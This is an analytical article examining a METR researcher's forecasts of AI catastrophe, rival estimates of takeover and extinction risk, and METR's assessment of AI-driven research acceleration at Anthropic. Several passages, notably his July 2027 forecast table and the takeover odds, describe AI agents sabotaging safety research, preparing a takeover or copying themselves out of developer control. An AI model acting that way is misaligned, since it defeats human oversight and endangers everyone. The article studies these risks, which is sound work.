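| By mid-2025, AI scores about 85 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs | Too high; he later called the error slight |
| By the end of 2025, AI assistants can do most two-hour software tasks | About right on METR's tasks, where GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of just over two hours in August 2025; less clear for real work |
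| A high score in 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Too early: 40 per cent at the end of 2025, then 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| Strong public attention to AI in 2025 | Too early: it arrived in September 2026 |
| By the end of 2026, AI agents competently do coding tasks that take days | Close, depending on how reliable "competently" has to be |
| By the end of 2026, staff at AI companies are "thoroughly freaked out" | True of some, to judge by Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply |
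| In late 2026, the US government locks down the leading AI companies, in a form bordering on nationalisation | Wrong so far |
| By the end of 2027, AGI | Open |

The FrontierMath scores come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares many people's forecasts with what happened. Todd also found that AI's time horizon at 80 per cent reliability reached three hours in April 2026, which most forecasters on one panel had not expected until the end of the year. His own guess of six hours by year's end looked on track. Six hours isn't "multi-day", but the horizon at 50 per cent reliability is longer.

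Jurkovic's errors on these capability questions were mostly about timing. His FrontierMath forecast looked too optimistic in December 2025, but nine months later AI had solved nearly all of the test. In his own review of his 2025 predictions, he thought they had held up "pretty well", which is fair for the benchmarks.

AI 2027 has also proved fairly accurate. Todd reported that events had moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, which made it one of the more accurate forecasts he looked at. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by that measure. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution to its own development was five months ahead of the scenario.

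Readers who dismissed Jurkovic's dates in 2025 because of the model's flaws would have been less prepared for 2026 than readers who took the dates seriously. This doesn't make the model sound, since a badly built forecast can still land near the right date.

### What his METR work qualifies him to judge

Jurkovic was one of eleven contributors to METR's latest round of capability tests. Six days before his letter, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

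In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also assessed Anthropic's account of the risk that its models might pursue goals their developers never intended. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. METR made small wording changes after the company commented.

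Indian newspapers have reported that he took part in safety testing of GPT-5, which would fit this sort of work. METR evaluated that model, but the newspapers are so far the only source for his involvement.

Jurkovic's record is stronger on AI's abilities, the focus of his job at METR, than on their effects on society. In the December 2024 post he also put the chance of nuclear war in the next ten years at around 15 per cent, mostly because of the tensions he expected AI to cause, an estimate that METR's tests cannot check. His one clear miss was about Washington, and in February he complained that better AI had changed the world less than he expected.

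The letter's predictions about lost jobs and cancelled holidays concern AI's effects on society, so a reader can reasonably trust them less than the claim that AI may surpass the smartest humans in 2027.

### Forecasts that come due in July 2027

After the Hugging Face break-in, Jurkovic posted some quick forecasts on LessWrong for the period up to 1 July 2027.

| Event | His odds |
|---|---|
| A cyberattack costlier than NotPetya, the 2017 attack that did about $10 billion of damage | 60% |
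| Another case like Hugging Face, in which a company loses days of work fighting off AI agents | 50% |
| Someone catches AI agents seriously sabotaging safety research at an AI company, or laying the ground for a takeover | 30% |
| Public reports that a near-frontier AI copied itself out of its developer's control without a human telling it to | 25% |
| A cyberattack ten times as costly as NotPetya | 10% |
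| A power cut of more than a day for over 10 million people, in a country not at war | 5% |
| An amateur assassinates an important political figure with substantial help from AI agents | 5% |
| A biological weapon made with substantial AI help spreads and eventually kills more people than COVID did | 1% |

If an AI copied itself out, he saw a 50 per cent chance that the company couldn't be sure it had found and deleted every copy. Combined with the 25 per cent, that makes about a one-in-eight chance of an AI loose on the internet by July.

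These are rough numbers, and Jurkovic called some of them hard to estimate. The power-cut forecast doesn't mention AI, so taken literally it would include outages caused by storms and ordinary equipment failures. He also noted that the events are correlated, since one very bad incident could cause several of them at once, but said he'd be happy for people to score him on each one separately.

Jurkovic's 1 per cent forecast is much closer than anything in the letter to the Akila News headline about AI causing more deaths than corona. It covers only biological weapons that start to spread by 1 July 2027. But Jurkovic is more worried than many people in his field, and he still thought this disaster was very unlikely to start by then.

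## The odds: a coin toss by 2030, 5 to 20 per cent by the end of 2027

Jurkovic's two best-known estimates are about 50 per cent by the end of 2030 and 5 to 20 per cent by the end of 2027. They cover different events, though they look like one forecast at two dates. Most comparisons between his odds and other people's are unreliable for the same reason.

### What each number covers

The coin toss is the combined chance of destruction or disempowerment by 2030, assuming no deliberate slowdown. The 5 to 20 per cent is the chance that there will be no holiday celebrations at the end of 2027, because of either an AI takeover or some other severe disruption of everyday life. Faisal doesn't mention a slowdown assumption for this second estimate.

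If an AI system seized control in the summer of 2027 and ended ordinary life, that would count towards both numbers. A cyberattack that cut off power and payments across a continent in December 2027, with everything working again by February, would count only towards the 5 to 20 per cent. If AI systems made every important decision by 2029 but people still put up Christmas trees, that would count only towards the coin toss. The coin toss doesn't cover every catastrophe, since an engineered plague that killed a billion people in 2029 would count towards neither number as long as the survivors still ran the world.

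The holiday forecast is also vague about scale, since "people" might mean Jurkovic's family, Americans or nearly everyone. The top of its range is four times the bottom. Jurkovic has no sample to calculate a margin of error from, so he probably gave a range because he couldn't settle on one figure.

Without his odds for a world that does slow down, we can't work out his overall estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that a slowdown has an even chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10 per cent. The overall risk would then be half of 50 plus half of 10, or 30 per cent. A reader could therefore accept his 50 per cent figure for a world that doesn't slow down and still think humanity's chances are much better than even.

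### What one outcome can prove

Jurkovic's estimate implies an 80 to 95 per cent chance that people will celebrate as usual at the end of 2027, so a normal Christmas that year wouldn't show that he was wrong. A catastrophe wouldn't show that his figure was right either, because someone who had said 3 per cent would also have allowed for one.

One outcome can still change how much a reader trusts a forecaster. Imagine a sceptic who puts the risk by the end of 2030 at 1 per cent. If nobody slows AI down and humanity is fine when 2031 begins, the sceptic will have given that outcome a 99 per cent chance and Jurkovic 50 per cent, so the evidence favours the sceptic by about two to one. A reader who had trusted them equally should then be about two-thirds confident in the sceptic. This shift is modest, because the evidence is only as strong as one toss landing heads would be for a coin having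 heads on both sides.

A catastrophe would favour Jurkovic's forecast by 50 to 1, though if it were extinction, nobody would be left to use that evidence. If governments did slow AI down, the coin-toss estimate would no longer apply, so a safe 2031 wouldn't count against it. Critics can fairly complain that this makes the forecast hard to test, because if people heed the warning, there will be little evidence of whether they needed it.

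### Whether the two figures fit together

The chance of getting through all four years safely is the product of the chances for each year, because a catastrophe in 2029 can happen only if there wasn't one in 2027 or 2028. A 50 per cent risk over four years therefore doesn't work out to 12.5 per cent a year.

The end of 2030 is about 4.1 years after the letter. If the danger is constant over that period, a 50 per cent total risk implies a yearly chance of safety of about 0.84, because 0.84 to the power of 4.1 is about 0.5. The risk is therefore about 16 per cent a year, and about 17 per cent by the end of 2027, just over 13 months after the letter.

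That is within Jurkovic's range of 5 to 20 per cent, though near the top. The table shows how high the risk in later years must be for different 2027 figures, assuming for now that the whole 2027 figure is a risk of destruction or disempowerment.

| Risk by the end of 2027 | Risk in each of 2028, 2029 and 2030 | Part of the 50 per cent that falls after 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 19% | 45 points |
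| 17% (even spread) | About 16% | 33 points |
| 20% | About 14.5% | 30 points |

In the first row, the chance of being safe at the end of 2027 is 0.95. For that to fall to 0.5 over the following three years, the chance of staying safe through all three must be 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53. If the risk is the same each year, the chance of staying safe in any one year is the cube root of 0.53, or about 0.81, which leaves a risk of about 19 per cent a year.

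But the 2027 figure includes some risk of disruption without a takeover, which doesn't count towards the coin toss. Removing it lowers the early risk, so the later risk must be higher. If such disruption makes up half of the figure, the later years carry about 20 per cent each in the first row and about 18 per cent in the last. If it makes up the whole figure, they carry at most about 21 per cent each. Including the chance of a quiet loss of power in 2027 that left the holidays intact would slightly lower the later risk.

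The two figures are therefore consistent. Over most of the 5 to 20 per cent range, they imply that the danger grows after 2027, which fits Jurkovic's view that human-level AI is about as likely to arrive after the end of that year as before it. At least 30 percentage points of the 50 per cent risk fall after 2027, so headlines about a 2027 crisis emphasise the wrong year.

But consistency is easy to achieve with a range this wide. A forecaster whose odds for both dates were a twentieth of Jurkovic's would also be consistent.

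### Other people's odds

Paul Christiano's odds are the closest match to Jurkovic's. He heads the Alignment Research Center, used to run the US government's AI Safety Institute and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked him about the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within 6 to 12 months. Christiano said it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year, and significantly higher if developers continued at full speed. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen. A week earlier, in a Toronto lecture, he had put the three-year risk near 50 per cent if AI companies don't take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

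In remarks quoted in *Driverless* (Wells 2026), Christiano told his Toronto audience that a takeover would mean that AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots". Anyone who tried to stop them, Donald Trump included, would have as much success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after the takeover, but he didn't include those deaths in his definition.

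Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is gloomier about survival. He co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When a podcast host asked whether the chance of humans being gone in ten years was above 50 per cent, he said it looked that way to him. Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares compared his confidence to watching someone play chess against Magnus Carlsen, where he would be sure who wins but not which piece gives checkmate. Soares also said he didn't think the outcome was inevitable.

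In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) gave about a 50 per cent chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, but gave no date. The lower odds that Evan Hubinger and Geoffrey Hinton gave in September are for extinction only.

Surveys are a better guide to typical views. In February 2026, organisers polled attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field, and 59 agreed to share their answers. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) gives their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 as 25 per cent. The answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with the middle half between 14 and 50.

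The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, polls a broader panel of AI experts. It also polls superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions. Its survey of May and June 2026 asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's odds of this by 2030 as 0.08 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 1 per cent if it progresses rapidly. For 2100, the figures are 2 and 10 per cent.

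The only superforecaster median in that summary is for a much smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters gave it a 70 per cent chance by 2050, the experts 62 per cent and the general public 35 per cent. The superforecaster figures below for AI catastrophe itself come from an older tournament, which the same institute ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. dig.watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* compares the tournament's results.

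| Who | Odds | Event | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | About 50% | Humanity destroyed or disempowered | End of 2030 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Jurkovic | 5 to 20% | People can't celebrate the holidays because of a takeover or severe disruption | End of 2027 | None reported |
| Christiano | Near 50% | AI takeover | Late 2029 | AI companies take no proactive steps |
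| Christiano | About 10% | AI takeover | Late 2027 | None |
| Soares | More than 50% | Humanity gone | Late 2036 | None stated |
| Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | No date | None stated |
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | None stated |
| Hinton | 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | None stated |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 (median) | 25% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | None |
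| AI experts, 2026 (median) | 1% | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2030 | Rapid AI progress |
| AI experts, 2026 (median) | 0.08% | The same | 2030 | Slow AI progress |
| AI experts, 2022 (median) | 12% | AI catastrophe | 2100 | None |
| AI experts, 2022 (median) | 3% | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | None |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | 2.1% | AI catastrophe | 2100 | None |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | 0.38% | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | None |

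Others share Jurkovic's estimate of 50 per cent, but it is well above the median even among the AI safety leaders. Three-quarters of them gave 50 per cent or less for the rest of the century, while his estimate covers only four years. The condition he attaches to it explains some of the difference. Timing may also explain some, since the safety leaders answered nine months before METR's report on Anthropic.

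That report also makes Christiano's support less independent than it looks. Constantin noted that Christiano cited METR's finding about Anthropic as one reason for his change of view, and Jurkovic moved his dates after the same report. To the extent that both rely on it, they will tend to be right or wrong together.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates differ partly because people count different outcomes. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what could be "similarly bad" to extinction, and objected that "AI" is too imprecise a name for a hazard. The safety leaders had similar trouble with "disempowerment", and their median combines answers that treat it differently. One put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.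 Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence.

Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in the discussion under that survey, guesses that if AI takes over, literal extinction is about 25 per cent likely within 300 years, and that on average about half of the people now alive would die. If Jurkovic's 50 per cent referred only to AI takeover, Greenblatt's figure would imply a 12.5 per cent chance of extinction. That is close to Hubinger's number, although the periods differ a great deal. Jurkovic may not share Greenblatt's view, but two people could give headline numbers of 50 and 10 per cent and still agree about nearly everything if one were estimating takeover and the other extinction.

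Differences in definition don't explain the gap with the expert panel as easily. To get a probability of disaster from powerful AI, a forecaster multiplies the chance that such AI arrives in time by the chance that it then goes badly. The panel's rapid scenario assumes the arrival, with AI matching or beating the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. Even in that scenario, the median expert gave disaster only a 1 per cent chance. If only such AI could cause the disaster, Jurkovic's 50 per cent requires at least a 50 per cent chance that it goes badly once it arrives. So the disagreement is mostly about what very capable AI would do to people, and evidence of faster progress won't settle it.

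Judging by the panel's written explanations, one reason for the difference is that some forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into protective rules before the death toll reached a tenth of humanity. Jurkovic's estimate assumes that nobody slows AI development, so it mostly excludes that possibility. The panel also counted only mass deaths, so a bloodless takeover would add nothing to its figure.

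Selection affects every group in the table. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand is unlikely to build a career on it or travel to a summit about it, so a poll of safety leaders will produce high estimates. The organisers acknowledged this. One critic of their survey guessed that the people invited represented about 30 per cent of the thinking on the subject, and complained that some had read memos promoting particular priorities before they answered. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before seeing the memos, and that their views varied widely.

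Superforecasters may have a different bias, towards expecting things to stay roughly as they are. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes their record as one of accuracy "over short time horizons", where that is often a good assumption. It may be a bad one for a technology with no precedent, but nobody can tell from their scores, because no group has a record of predicting human extinction. Without that feedback, careful people can continue to disagree widely. Among everyone in the 2022 tournament who gave an extinction risk above zero, the lowest twentieth put it at less than one in a million and the highest twentieth at 37 per cent or more.

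### Whether to act on numbers like these

Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that people should stop giving such figures. He writes that when an alignment lead at Anthropic says "10 per cent", most people hear an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. The objection also applies to Jurkovic, because the label "METR researcher" makes his 50 per cent sound like a METR measurement, and METR's tests measure only what AI can do.

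Others worry about the effect on the public. In *The contagion of fear* (The Observation Deck, 2026), Bryan Cantrill recalled a prank from his first year at university. He and some friends ran into a computer lab full of humanities students and shouted that a virus was spreading. The students screamed and pulled out cables, and the pranksters couldn't undo the panic. The students panicked because they trusted people who knew about computers, and Jurkovic's readers are in much the same position. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since Cantrill knew there was no virus and Jurkovic appears to believe his warning.

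A single probability can also distract from what exactly might happen. In *P(doom)*, the software developer Ronacher (2026) found it more useful to hear a concrete danger described, as Anthropic's chief executive had done with networks of hijacked computers that nobody can get rid of. Ronacher shared many of the same concerns, but he mainly feared what AI does to the people who live with it.

These are good reasons to distrust the precision of the coin-toss estimate, but they don't show that the risk is small. Someone who rejects the estimate still has to decide what to do, and doing nothing amounts to treating the risk as negligible, which is also a judgement without a track record.

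The argument for acting holds even if the odds are far below 50 per cent. Under rapid progress, the expert panel put the chance of losing a tenth of the world's population, about 830 million people, at 1 per cent by 2030. On average, that is as bad as the certain loss of 8.3 million lives, more than the 7.1 million recorded deaths from COVID. Even the slow-progress figure of 0.08 per cent comes to about 660,000 deaths. Governments spend heavily to prevent disasters of that size.

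A well-known weakness of this reasoning is that a big enough disaster, multiplied by any probability above zero, seems to justify almost any measure, including ones that don't work. So the probability needs more support than one person's hunch, and the measure has to reduce the risk without excessive downsides. The panel's 1 per cent is better supported than Jurkovic's 50 per cent because it is the middle of many people's estimates, though they too had no past human extinction to learn from.

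Most decisions can be judged by whether they would still make sense if the true risk were about 1 per cent. If they would, the argument over Jurkovic's number hardly matters. Soares's decision to stop paying into his retirement account about ten years ago does depend on the higher odds. If he is wrong, he will reach old age without those savings.

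## Whether AI could surpass the smartest people in 2027

Much of the letter's urgency comes from the claim that AI could surpass the smartest humans as early as 2027. If Jurkovic is wrong by twenty years, governments and families have time to prepare. As Faisal worded it, the claim is only that this could happen, so even a one-in-ten chance would make it true. People who think the chance is much higher mostly rely on arguments about recursive self-improvement and on measurements that METR published three weeks before the letter.

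### The loop in numbers

Much of building a frontier model is engineering, such as writing code and setting up computers, and AI now does a lot of it. AI is also getting better at research tasks. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* cites a test in which AI reruns the analysis behind published papers. The success rate rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the highest the test could measure fifteen months later.

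A "year of progress" here means the amount AI improved in twelve months before it began speeding up research. If AI then doubled the speed of research, a year of progress would take six months. If nothing else changed, every calendar year after that would bring two years of progress, which is fast but isn't a feedback loop, because the pace would stay the same.

For a feedback loop, each improvement must speed up the search for the next one. Suppose the first year of progress takes six months, and every year of progress doubles the speed of research again. The second then takes three months, the third takes six weeks, and the total never exceeds 6 ÷ (1 − ½) = 12 months, so progress would become unlimited within a year. In practice, the doubling would have to stop, because the ninth year of progress would have to fit into about 17 hours, and training a large model takes weeks.

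The loop might slow down earlier because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. The table is still based on the assumption that each year of progress doubles the speed of research, but now also on the assumption that each year of progress takes more work than the last.

| Work needed for each year of progress, compared with the one before | Time taken by the first four | Progress in the first 12 months |
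|---|---|---|
| The same | 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months | No limit on paper |
| 1.5 times as much | 6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.5 months | About 2.4 years |
| Twice as much | 6 months each | 2 years |
| 3 times as much | 6, 9, 13.5 and 20 months | About 1.7 years |

In the third row, the growing difficulty cancels the growing help, and research continues at double speed. In the last row, the difficulty grows faster than the help, so research slows until the third year of progress takes longer than it would have before AI helped.

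Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research. Ideas were getting harder to find before AI could help, and companies kept up the pace by hiring more people and buying more chips. If progress speeds up, a company that used to have twelve months between steps to recruit people and receive chips would have six, then three. Even so, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict automated research could compress many years of progress into months.

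### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic invited METR to look at its data and talk to its staff while preparing to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company with shares to sell might welcome evidence that its technology is advancing quickly, though perhaps not evidence that the technology is getting harder to control.

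The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's researchers interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal figures on test scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power Anthropic devoted to training. As usual, METR accepted free use of the company's models but no payment.

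*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the fullest account of the method. Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, along with the date each became available to most Anthropic staff. Those dates matter because a model the public hasn't heard of can spend months helping to build its successor. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests for data.

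Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. A year of progress at the old rate would take a little over nine months at 1.3 times the speed and four months at 3 times. The range is a judgement, not a statistical interval, and it applies only to "well-specified" tasks, which have clear instructions and a checkable result.

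The part of the evidence that outsiders can see is an index called AECI. It is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score. METR's figures for it vary a good deal with the method of calculation:

| Calculation | Growth since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
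| Other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test questions is spread | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and Brinsa notes that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. At the low end of the range in the middle row, there is hardly any acceleration. METR offered two explanations for the bottom row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

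So the index alone can't establish that progress has doubled. METR's confidence comes partly from other evidence, but METR said Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the details could help its competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of the conclusions, but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

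According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together, so there is no good reason to think the missing pages contain proof.

METR's staff confidently ruled out the explanation that Anthropic had simply increased its computing power for training faster than before. They thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic employees disagreed about AI's share. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

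METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Forecasts of superhuman AI in 2027 depend heavily on that finding, but it is also one of the hardest to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.)

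METR's record is some reason to trust its judgement where nobody else can see the data. In May, METR (2026) told Anthropic that its February report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR published another critical review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), alongside the November assessment. Its staff agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

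### Other explanations for the speed-up

Even if Anthropic's progress has doubled, the loop may not be the cause. The best alternative explanation comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of notes on LessWrong. Progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed across the industry in the second half of 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which learn to work through problems step by step by being rewarded for correct answers. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed none.

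Progress in Anthropic's models also sped up by a factor of roughly two, about a year later. If coding agents had caused this on top of the earlier change, the leading edge of the field should be advancing about four times as fast as the original trend, but it isn't. Each company's pace has doubled once, perhaps because Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

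This explanation fits the smaller figure of 1.4 times for all developers, and METR cautioned that a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could exaggerate the later rise. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October. The reasons for that judgement are mostly redacted, so outsiders can't tell which is right.

Another possibility is that Anthropic's scores jumped once. Its Mythos models belong to a line above Opus, previously its largest. If Mythos brought a single large improvement, a straight line through the scores before and after would look like acceleration. Mowshowitz thought this a valid reading of the public models, but the unreleased models kept improving too quickly for a jump to be the full explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user had an AI redraw METR's graph and found that a jump fitted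 the data well if the slope afterwards was also 1.63 times the earlier slope. That would still be a large acceleration, though much less than a doubling.

### From a doubled pace to researchers ten times as fast

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, thinks the report is the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), she argued that a doubling of progress would require AI to speed up human researchers by much more than two. Her reasoning, with some arithmetic filled in, goes like this:

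1. Models improve because companies use more compute to train them and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, making two in all. If compute still contributes one, doubling the total to four means that methods must contribute three, so researchers must improve them three times as fast. If methods were already contributing two-thirds of the total, the figure is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
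2. To find better methods, researchers need compute for their experiments as well as their own time. If the two matter equally and compute stays on its old path, progress grows with the square root of the researchers' speed. Finding methods two to three times as fast therefore takes researchers who work four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the pace after several months of this, researchers may now need to be about ten times as fast.

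Cotra compares this to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't have the same effect, since they would get in one another's way.

In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra thought the match was surprisingly good. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Programmers in its early 2025 trial had overestimated the effect of AI tools by about 40 percentage points, and METR (2026) took this into account when designing its own survey this May. An earlier Anthropic survey had suggested that staff were four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what exactly the question had been and how long people had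 spent answering it.

Code is easier to count than productivity. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents must have at least doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

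A discussion under the LessWrong copy of Kwa's post shows why the answer isn't obvious. If programming takes half of a researcher's week and the rest can't go any faster, even instant programming can only double the researcher's output. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that the rest of the job has sped up too, or that much of the extra code adds little. One commenter said their team could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often.

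Cotra derived her tenfold figure from METR's doubling, so it also isn't separate evidence for that doubling. If late reasoning training caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, the researchers could be far less than ten times as fast.

Anthropic warned in its filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for AI-driven acceleration. The threshold is met when overall progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

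### The forecasts that followed

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published new forecast dates, focusing on what they call a superhuman AI researcher. A company with such a system would rather fire all its human researchers than give up the AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. All of the forecasters now think one will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

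The same forecasters gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would reach the broader milestone in Jurkovic's claim, beating top experts at virtually all tasks, before 2028.

They calculated from METR's doubling and its estimate of AI's share that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They then used several methods to project when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| What the method projects forward | Date |
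|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", or judgement about which experiments to run, at the recent pace of improvement | July or September 2027 |
| Employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| The extra research help that comes with each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming a loop that runs on better software alone | Some time in 2027 |
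| The group's main model, keeping only the simulated futures that match a speed-up of 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems because they all start from largely the same few figures about AI progress, many of them from Anthropic. The February date is especially fragile. If AI's true contribution is a factor of 1.3, the forecasters kept the wrong simulations. When they required the simulations to match a slower pace in May, the date moved later.

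Their earlier forecasts are a reason for caution too. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved one median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they found that even their most aggressive model had given the new pace less than a 4 per cent chance. They were right to change their minds after such a big surprise, but it also shows how little they could learn from their model about the near future. They wrote the November post in a hurry and warned that it might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the overall conclusion.

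Others were surprised too. Mowshowitz noted that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's automation figures and concluded that its model Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

Paul Christiano gave the most widely discussed forecast, in three lectures and an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He told Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. By superintelligence he meant systems that are much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. He also argued that an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could be that capable without years of experience in the outside world. The day after the interview, the Swedish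 mathematician Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that it had given him another reason to shorten his own timelines.

Taken literally, Christiano's figure means superintelligence is twice as likely not to arrive within the year as to arrive. The figure is still extraordinary, and it puts him near the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range.

### Whether computing power will hold the loop back

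Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI is improving quickly but doubts that better software alone can produce an explosion. In such an explosion, AI would make perhaps ten years of progress in six months by finding more efficient ways to use a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years, because he thinks the evidence so far is too weak to justify more. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50 per cent.

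Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

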